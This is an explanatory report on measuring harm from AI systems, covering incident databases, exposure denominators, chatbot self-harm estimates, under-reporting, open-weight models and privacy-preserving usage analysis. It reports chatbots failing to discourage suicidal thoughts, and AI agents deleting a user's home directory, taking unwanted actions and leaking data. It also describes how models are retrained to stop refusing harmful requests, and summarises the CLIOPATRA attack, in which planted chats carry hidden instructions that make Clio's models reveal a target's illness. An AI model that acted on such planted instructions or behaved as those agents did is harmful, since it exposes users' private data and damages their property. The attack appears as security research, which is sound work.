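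Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based count can be checked against better records. Companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days, and must also report their mileage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shifting one series to allow for slow press coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each source to assign every month a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

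The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID, whose entries include a few incidents outside California and some involving Teslas that a human was supervising. Journalists also have little reason to cover a scraped bumper. Still, if the database tracks a harm as visible as a car crash so poorly, its monthly counts are weak evidence about trends in harms that happen in private. People still treat the counts as evidence of those trends. Abraham and colleagues describe how, four days after an AIID blog post on deepfake fraud, the Guardian covered it under a headline ending in "study finds".

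Cars also have an obvious measure of exposure, which is miles driven. Most other uses of AI do not, and *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes this as the field's most important unsolved measurement problem. For example, nearly every large US employer uses software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

Even where people could count uses of AI, they would have to agree on what counts as a use. Santoro lists three options for a hospital: every output of an AI system, every recommendation that a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. Suppose a hospital links ten injuries to AI in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 recommendations and 10,000 encounters. The rate is one injury per 100,000 outputs, per 5,000 recommendations or per 1,000 encounters. All three rates are correct, and a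 vendor would naturally advertise the first because it is the lowest. Establishing that AI caused the injuries would also require a comparison with patients treated without it.

### A framework for trends

Because public data are poor, Mengesha and colleagues focus on the easier question of whether harm and exposure rose or fell between two periods, and give much less weight to the level of either. A bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out of the comparison. If one victim in 20 complains in both years, twice as many complaints means twice as many victims.

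The first step is to write a precise question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" A question about teenagers who died by suicide will match far fewer incidents than one about adults and teenagers who were harmed in any way. Fixing the wording in advance stops an analyst from switching between the two.

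The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best of four tiers of evidence available for each:

1. Read the number from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Incident databases normally supply only a lower bound on harm. The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the answer deserves.

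Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per exposure, and the two trends together place the question in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is unknown or nearly flat, the question is "Unclassifiable". The label "Mitigating" is easy to misread, because total harm can still be growing. US regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. By the framework's rough estimate, the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period. Reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, which counts as "Mitigating" even though reported crashes nearly doubled.

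The framework gave no estimate for wrongful arrests after facial recognition, AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, or deepfake investment scams. In the last two, as with deliberate misuse generally, exposure is the number of attempted attacks, which is hard to count because neither the attackers nor the people who ignore scam messages report the failed attempts. Giving no estimate is more honest than guessing, but it leaves regulators without an answer on some of the harms they worry about most.

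### The self-harm case

The main worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The goal is to estimate how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

No public source answers this directly. The closest is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 850 million weekly users, Mengesha and colleagues' figure for December 2025, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI called the estimate initial and warned that small differences in measurement can greatly affect numbers this low.

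The calculation runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the US. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic gives the US users of all chatbots, who increased from about 34 million to 243 million a week.
2. If 0.15% of them have such a conversation each week, there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
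3. The share of undesired responses is assumed to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million undesired conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure about threefold, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper misprints this ratio as 3/1.7, which would mean an increase.

Whether chatbots became safer per conversation depends on the assumed shares of undesired responses, so this result rests on less evidence than the list of sources suggests. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by that share, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the share, which is 60% in 2024 and averages 33% in 2025. The 0.15% cancels out, and so do the user numbers, except that they give the later months of 2025 more weight.

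Those shares are close to the scores in OpenAI's own tests, in which the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 77% of cases and the October version in 91%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In addition, an undesired response is any response that does not fully meet OpenAI's standards, a much broader category than responses that encourage suicide. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably far too high.

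The direction of the trend is easier to believe. OpenAI estimated that its latest changes cut undesired responses about self-harm by 65%, close to the 60% cut implied by the assumed fall from 20% to 8%. The evidence for the earlier, larger improvement is weaker. Experts who graded difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model, while the assumed shares imply 87% fewer. If the share of undesired responses had fallen only to 29% in August and stayed there, harm per exposure in 2025 would have been about 0.7 times its 2024 level. That is still a fall, but all the evidence for it comes from OpenAI, which makes the product.

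The incident databases add little. An automated search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) put the lower bound on harm at two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of that increase, and one summarises a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That figure counts users in distress rather than bad answers, so it can't serve as a lower bound on bad answers.

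Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation to express their uncertainty. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, drew many random values within those limits, and classified each draw. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating".

The 58.6% assigned to "Mitigating" is lower than the simulated probability that harm per exposure fell. Putting the rounded estimates into the published formulas gives a fall in about 82% of draws, a rise in about 14% and almost no change in the rest. To penalize uncertainty about direction, the method subtracts the 14 from the 82, treats only the resulting 68% as classifiable, and divides it between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to their draws. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although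 in this case one was calculated from the other. The error factors were rough judgments, so the decimal place overstates the precision of the result.

### Whether other chatbots resemble ChatGPT

The calculation applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, ChatGPT's largest rival.

A study of simulated teenagers in crisis suggests that companion chatbots, which offer users a character to talk to, respond less well than general assistants. Ryan Brewster and colleagues held 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions. According to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025), all the general assistants had content policies on self-harm, but only 46.7% of the companions did. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*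 reported that the companions did worse on all five measures of quality, including whether they recognised that a user needed professional help. The general assistants still failed to suggest a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations.

Suppose ChatGPT accounted for 8 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025 and other chatbots for 4 million. If the others had not improved since 2024, 60% of their conversations would have been undesired, and the total would be about 5.1 million undesired conversations instead of 4 million. Harm per exposure would still have fallen to 0.7 of its 2024 level. Even if all 4 million had been undesired, the overall share would be 56%, below the 60% assumed for 2024. The trend would reverse only if other chatbots had started out better than ChatGPT and then become much worse.

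So the assumption affects the size of the estimate more than its direction. It could also hide a worsening trend among teenagers. Companion apps are popular with them, and they feature in most of the well-known suicide cases, but an average dominated by adults using ChatGPT would barely change if things got worse for them. Repeating the exercise for 2026 would be harder because the one company that has published these figures no longer has most of the market (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

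### How medicine estimates under-reporting

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect, but most do not. To find out how many reports are missing, researchers follow a group of patients, count every side effect they can find, and check how many reached the official reporting system.

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often drug side effects go unreported. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The true total would be less than six times the reported total at 82% and 50 times at 98%, so a small difference in the unreported share can greatly change the estimate.

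Serious cases are not reliably reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Reporting rates vary too much between countries and hospitals to be applied to chatbots.

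*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports of adverse reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. Dividing the first rate by the second estimates the share of reactions that people report, without matching individual patients. An AI provider knows how many conversations it handles, so it could do the same with complaints.

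In an earlier example, users of the invented provider complained about 840 of the 7,000 harmful conversations in its logs. Suppose the provider tries to estimate that total from the complaints. It recruits volunteers, closely follows 200,000 of their conversations, and finds 200 harmful ones, 24 of which the users had reported. The reporting rate is then 12%, and dividing 840 by 0.12 gives 7,000. With sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 5,100 to 11,200, and people who volunteer to be watched may behave differently from other users.

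Asking people whether they report incidents is cheaper, but it misses the incidents they never noticed. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey in which 38% of health workers admitted that they had not always reported suspected reactions. Of those who had never filed a report, 78% said they would have done so if they had come across a reaction. Some of them had presumably seen reactions without recognising them.

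People harmed by AI are likely to have more trouble recognising the cause than people harmed by drugs. A patient usually knows which pills they took, but the victim of a scam may never learn that a model wrote the message. For ordinary consumer fraud, Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which only about 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. From this they estimate that the 42,000 US complaints in 2024 about a type of cryptocurrency scam represent about 850,000 victims. The surveys behind the 4.8% figure ended in 2017, before generative AI was in common use, and nobody knows how many of the scams involved AI. An estimated reporting rate may also become outdated faster for AI than for drugs, because drugs stay the same for years while a provider may replace its model within months.

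### Designs for better reporting

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed combining three kinds of report. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what happened to them. Each kind of report would include some incidents that the others miss. A company may know about a failure that no user noticed, and a user knows about an injury that happened after the conversation ended.

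Voluntary reports are especially useful for near misses, which the news rarely covers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that aviation staff report near misses through a mature confidential system, while healthcare AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised. Company reports can also explain more than public databases. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), these databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into types, while developers and the businesses that deploy their models can collect comprehensive data on what their own systems did.

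Having several reporting channels helps researchers estimate rates mainly because a complete channel can calibrate the rest. If every hospital had to report every death involving an AI system, researchers could see what share of those deaths also appeared in voluntary reports and in the news. If no channel is complete, they would need capture-recapture, which relies on assumptions about how the channels are related. Either way, the channels must describe incidents in the same terms, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists a common taxonomy and reporting system as a condition for analysing incidents in bulk. Reports would be more useful if companies also had to state their number of users or conversations.

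Individual reports can also be informative when the reporting rate is unknown. In 2025, Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu, Benjamin Recht and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a method that pools complaints as they arrive and tests whether any group is over-represented among them. In tests on vaccine side effect and mortgage decision data, the method identified groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using a fraction of the data used in the original discoveries.

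Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users and 30% of its complaints. If teenagers and adults are equally likely to report a harm, teenagers are being harmed at (30/10) / (70/90), or about 3.9 times, the adult rate, whether people report one harm in five or one in 500. If teenagers are twice as likely as adults to report a harm, the ratio falls to 1.9. The analyst therefore needs to know only how likely teenagers are to report a harm relative to adults. Teenagers would have to be about four times as likely for reporting alone to explain the whole difference.

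## Estimating use that no provider records

The invented provider can't read the 3 million conversations it handles each month under zero data retention (ZDR), but it knows how many there are. When people run a model on their own computers, nobody knows even the number of conversations, so researchers have to estimate both how much people use the model and how often that use leads to harm.

### What stays hidden

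Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. A person with a copy can run it offline, and the developer receives no prompts, replies or metadata. The developer also doesn't learn whether the person has changed the model, for example by training it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A company that hosts the same model for customers can keep ordinary logs, so only part of the model's use is hidden.

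*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones and links them to many misuse incidents. An estimate that leaves out private use of these models could therefore miss a good deal of harm.

Some chat services run the model on their own servers but can't read the conversations. The user's device encrypts each message so that only a sealed part of the server's processor can decrypt it, and the model runs inside that part, whose memory the operator can't inspect. The operator can still see which accounts connect, when, and roughly how much data they send. It therefore has some measure of exposure but doesn't know the harm rate, much like a provider with ZDR traffic.

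Researchers can partly replace the missing records with evidence from elsewhere.

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Exposure, very roughly | Don't show how much anyone uses a copy |
| Traffic through model-routing services | Exposure | Leaves out models on private computers |
| Population surveys | Exposure, and sometimes harm | People misunderstand questions or hide what they do |
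| Donated conversations | Prevalence of harm or warning signs | Donors differ from other users |
| Social media posts | Harm that people notice and discuss | Many harms never become posts |
| Police and hospital records | Harm | Seldom show whether AI was involved |

### Downloads, routing traffic and surveys

A download count shows how often a model's files have been fetched, which may have little to do with how many people use it. Suppose a model is downloaded 1 million times in a month. Some software companies run automated tests that may download the model again each time, and 200 test systems doing this 100 times a day would account for 600,000 of the downloads. Suppose almost all the other 400,000 downloads are by individuals who have ten conversations each, or about 4 million in total, and one is by a hosting company that serves 10 million conversations. That one download then accounts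 for most of the model's 14 million conversations.

Download counts miss copies that people pass to each other, and they don't show whether people who downloaded a model last year still use it. A version with its safeguards removed is usually counted separately under a different name. Download counts are more useful for comparing similar models, or one model over time, if automated fetching hasn't changed much.

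Model-routing services give software developers access to many models through one account. They forward each request to a company that runs the chosen model, so they can count actual use. But a request to a model on someone's own computer never passes through a router. Suppose a router forwards 2 million conversations a month to an open-weight model. The model's monthly total is 20 million if that is a tenth of its use, or 200 million if it is a hundredth. The router's data can't show which is closer. Routed requests may also differ from private ones, because people who want no oversight have a reason to avoid an intermediary.

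Population surveys can cover every kind of use, including private models and services whose conversations can't be read, but they can overestimate rare behaviour. Suppose 50 people in a survey of 10,000 run a model on their own computer, and all of them say so. If 0.5% of the others misunderstand the question, perhaps because they have a chatbot app on their laptop, they add about 50 more, and the survey reports about twice the true figure. A larger survey doesn't fix this false-alarm problem, which detectors also have.

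People may also lie about using a model for fraud. Randomised response, which hides each person's answer, can make it safer to tell the truth, but it makes the estimate less precise. Researchers can also survey people about harm, but if a harm affected one adult in 10,000 last year, a survey of 10,000 adults would find about one case.

### Donated conversations

Some researchers ask users to export and donate their chat histories. When the provider can't read the conversations, this may be the only way to study the text, since the user has the only readable copy. Donations can show what people ask for and how often a warning sign appears, but not how many conversations took place overall.

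Donated chat histories can make harmful conversations look rarer or more common than they are. Suppose 1% of users have had a harmful conversation, and 2% of the other users donate their histories. If people who had a harmful conversation are embarrassed and only 0.5% of them donate, about 0.25% of donors will have had one. If they feel wronged by the company and 10% donate, about 4.8% of donors will have had one. Researchers who see only the donations can't tell which has happened. Donors can also delete their worst conversations before donating, and a person who uses a model to commit crimes is unlikely to donate anything.

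### Multiplying test results by use

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so a researcher who can't observe private use can at least measure how the model responds to harmful requests. The estimate is then

harmful responses = conversations × share that make a harmful request × share of such requests the model fulfils in tests.

In the download example, individuals had 4 million conversations. If one in 1,000 asks for help with fraud, and the model helps with 30% of such requests in tests, it gives 1,200 harmful responses a month. Only the 30% comes from the tests. If one conversation in 100 asks for help with fraud, the estimate rises to 12,000. These figures count responses, many of which may never lead to a victim.

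Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. Finding none in 1,000 prompts gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a million prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same test to measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it gets the model to produce a harmful answer. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas almost every time but give instructions in one answer out of 10,000. The researchers use these probabilities to forecast how high the probability will be for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

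The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of data. An invented example with 1,000 test prompts shows what the line implies:

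| Prompts at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the set of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, although no test prompt succeeded more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

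Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from a small subset and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the set sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method, fitting a standard curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

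Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer, because small chances add up over many prompts. It may be the right number to use for a catastrophic harm, but an analyst studying a common harm such as fraud needs the average rate, which is hard to estimate from the worst prompt.

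### Why private use may not resemble the tests

Jones and colleagues account for a larger number of prompts in their forecasts, but they assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. They suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release, but the developer of an open-weight model has no record of private use to draw on. People who run a model privately may have chosen it because other services refused their requests, so they may ask for worse things than the average user does.

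People who run a model on their own computers can also keep trying. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A company that hosts the model might notice 99 refusals in a row and close the account, but on a private computer retrying only takes time. A determined user would also change the wording after each refusal, which these tests didn't simulate.

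The largest difference may be in the model. Suppose the original version helps with 1% of fraud requests and a version retrained to stop refusing helps with 95%. If a tenth of fraud requests go to the retrained version, the overall rate is about 10%. If nine-tenths do, it is about 86%. Bengio and colleagues recommend that, before releasing a model, developers test what it can do after being deliberately retrained for harm. Such a test would provide the 95% figure, but the analyst would still need to know how use is split between the versions, and download counts are weak evidence of that.

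### Harms that people describe on Reddit

An analyst can look for harm directly instead of estimating use. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about harm from any AI product. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that described an AI harm or a serious worry about one. It then summarised each post and extracted short descriptions of the harms, which the researchers had it merge into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

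User frustration was the most common category, at 45% of the posts, followed by false or inaccurate output at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. A post could belong to several categories. Many of the frustration posts were routine product complaints, which the researchers consider a low priority for policymakers. Other posts describe events that might never reach an incident database, such as an agent deleting a user's entire home directory.

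The study is strongest on timing. About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its model GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. The reaction was visible within days. Posts about agents taking unwanted actions and leaking data rose steeply in early 2026, as agents that could operate a user's computer became widely available.

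These posts don't show how common harm is. The 575,000 posts are 10% of those collected, but the researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm. The number of posts also doesn't match the number of people harmed, because one angry user can write 20 posts and most people who have a bad experience don't post about it. Some posts express fear of a harm that hasn't happened. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more highly educated than the general population. Rowe and colleagues therefore present the posts as an early warning, not as representative of public concern.

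The number of harm posts grew over the 18 months, but this could reflect more use, more harm or more interest in discussing harm. The choice of forums may also have exaggerated the growth, because the researchers picked them using posts from May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. A forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but had since gone quiet would probably have been left out.

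The filter's accuracy is also less certain than it looks. The researchers checked 50 posts that the model kept and 50 that it discarded. Their scores imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the discarded posts were really about AI harm, which gives a recall of 97%. But the model discarded about nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million discarded posts was about AI harm, the model missed about 100,000, and its recall on the whole collection was closer to 80%. Because the sample contained only one miss, the true number of missed posts could be several times higher or close to zero.

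### Police reports and AI-generated abuse images

Police and hospital records can include harm from any model, however privately someone used it. But they seldom mention AI, and a rise in fraud complaints, for example, could have many other causes.

Child sexual abuse material is one area where an organisation does record links to AI. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports from companies and the public and passes them to police. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That was about 22 times the 2024 figure of 67,000, which NCMEC's chief legal officer gave in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (Souras, 2025).

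Most of that increase came from Amazon, which submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse images in AI training data. Those reports did not reflect newly discovered abuse by people using AI, and they contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. About 182,000 of the other reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated material. That figure is a much better indicator of harm, but it is incomplete because companies cannot detect images that someone generates with an open-weight model and never uploads.

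### When Meta encrypted Messenger

Messaging services are a large-scale example of what happens to reports when a company can no longer read conversations. In December 2023, Meta began turning on end-to-end encryption by default in Facebook Messenger, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. It finished in the summer of 2024. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but doesn't require them to look for it.

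Reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of that drop occurred because Meta had started combining reports about the same viral image. When NCMEC counted the combined incidents separately, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, which was 7 million (19%) lower than in 2023. Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer. Souras calls encryption the most probable cause and says the fall doesn't mean that fewer crimes occurred.

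NCMEC campaigns for more detection, but Meta's own documents support the same conclusion. According to a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, Meta estimated in a February 2019 briefing, disclosed through a New Mexico court case, that its reports would have fallen from 18.4 million to 6.4 million if Messenger had been encrypted the year before. The abuse in that calculation had already happened, so the drop reflects only Meta's reduced ability to see it. IBTimes UK reported that when Meta announced the encryption in December 2023, an employee predicted in an internal message that the company's published enforcement figures would worsen the next year.

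An earlier episode in Europe makes it easier to separate changes in detection from changes in abuse. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy rules left companies unsure whether they could legally scan private messages. *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), a campaign page by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, states that reports about EU accounts fell by 58% in 18 weeks. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* gives the same percentage and dates the fall from the start of the restriction until a temporary exemption took effect. Legal doubt about scanning probably did not stop more than half of the abuse within 18 weeks. EU lawmakers let the exemption expire in April 2026 and adopted a new one in July, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would continue to detect the material, so this gap was a weaker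 test of how detection affects reports.

Other counts don't show a large fall in abuse. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse material in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. In November 2026, the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* reported that the year was on track to be the worst ever for sextortion of teenagers, in which criminals threaten to publish victims' private images unless the victims pay. These counts have biases too. For example, reports to NCMEC of adults enticing children online rose by 158% in 2025, partly because a 2024 law had made companies report them.

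Some of the drop may still be real. Meta told Reuters it had responded to the early warnings with new safety features, including accounts that stop unknown adults from contacting minors. Encryption may not explain all the drop in detection either, since Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less in 2024, for reasons NCMEC could not explain. But most of Facebook's drop probably happened because less was detected. The 2019 estimate predicted this, and the European case shows that reports can fall sharply when scanning becomes harder.

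The 7 million missing incidents are not a count of undetected victims. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using its reports to measure prevalence or the number of children abused. People also share the same images for years, so one victim can account for many reported files. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Company statistics may not show that anything is missing. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and detected over 97% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). That percentage covers only content Meta found, so it would be the same if Meta had missed another 33 million pieces in encrypted chats.

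An AI company that made its chats unreadable could expect a similar fall in the misuse it detects, even if its users behaved exactly as before. It could also rely less on user reports than Meta can. A person who receives an abusive message on Messenger can read it and report it, but the user is often the only person who can read a chat with an AI model. A user planning a fraud won't report the chat, and the eventual victim will never see it.

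## Usage statistics that protect privacy

Many providers can read their users' conversations but have good reasons not to let staff or outside researchers browse them, since people tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages. Providers can publish statistics about the conversations instead. But statistics that reveal little about any one person also tend to contain little information about rare events, including many serious harms.

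### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, in which a language model reads the conversations so that people don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts attributes such as its language and topic. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details.
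2. Software converts each topic summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and sorts the summaries into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude then checks the descriptions, and the system removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

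A request for an email about an overdue invoice might end up with 300 others in a cluster titled "Draft business emails about late payments". An analyst would see the title, the number of requests and perhaps the mix of languages, but none of the emails. At 2024 prices, a run cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so the invented provider could process its 7 million logged conversations for about $3,400 a month.

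To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject. On a second set covering 18 harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about such material and partly because the subjects overlapped. These figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations by topic and can't be used as a detector's sensitivity, because the second test didn't check whether Clio could tell harmful conversations from ordinary ones.

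### What Anthropic and others have used it for

In 2025, researchers used Clio to analyze more than four million conversations and find out which economic tasks people do with a chatbot's help, according to *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an alternative to Clio.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for harm more directly, using a privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. It estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and that about one in 330 involved a severely vulnerable user. The rarer category would appear about 1,100 times in the sample, so sampling error would typically be only about 3% of the estimate. Mistakes by the model that labelled the conversations could cause a much larger error.

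Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and used it for the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations. But Anthropic (2026) reported that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category. Some questions that had worked well when the researchers first tried them on a public set of chats gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

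The wording of a question can also produce false reports of harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will name a problem in every one, however minor. The prompts also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so a cluster's title can sound worse than the typical conversation in it. Anthropic recommends fixed categories, including "nothing notable", for measuring prevalence.

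### Attacks on published summaries

The simplest way for a summary to leak private information is to quote it. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations. When software described each cluster by quoting examples, planted text appeared in 50 of the 52 descriptions where it could have. Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. This removed every leak and cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. However, the deletion rules included patterns for the planted text, so they would probably do worse on real secrets. Clio's models are instructed to leave out private details, so the 50 leaks are little evidence of how often Clio would leak them.

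*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. Clio publishes a cluster only if it reaches a minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals. If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats that mention the same details and contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to keep those details and name the illness. These chats are too few to be published on their own, so if a matching cluster appears, the target's chat has probably joined it, and the cluster's description may name the illness.

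The researchers tried this attack on 100 artificial medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. With the most vulnerable family of models, the attacker could confidently name an illness in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Anthropic's models, the attacker could do so in 17% of cases and was always right. The attack gets harder as traffic grows. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against Anthropic's models in 26% of cases among 1,000 chats, but 2% among 100,000.

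Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but far more effort than it is worth. It reveals the sampling dates only after a study, and staff review every description. Sampling is also random, so if a study uses one conversation in 1,000, an attacker needs about 49,000 planted chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send huge numbers of conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, but they worked from published data and planted no chats.

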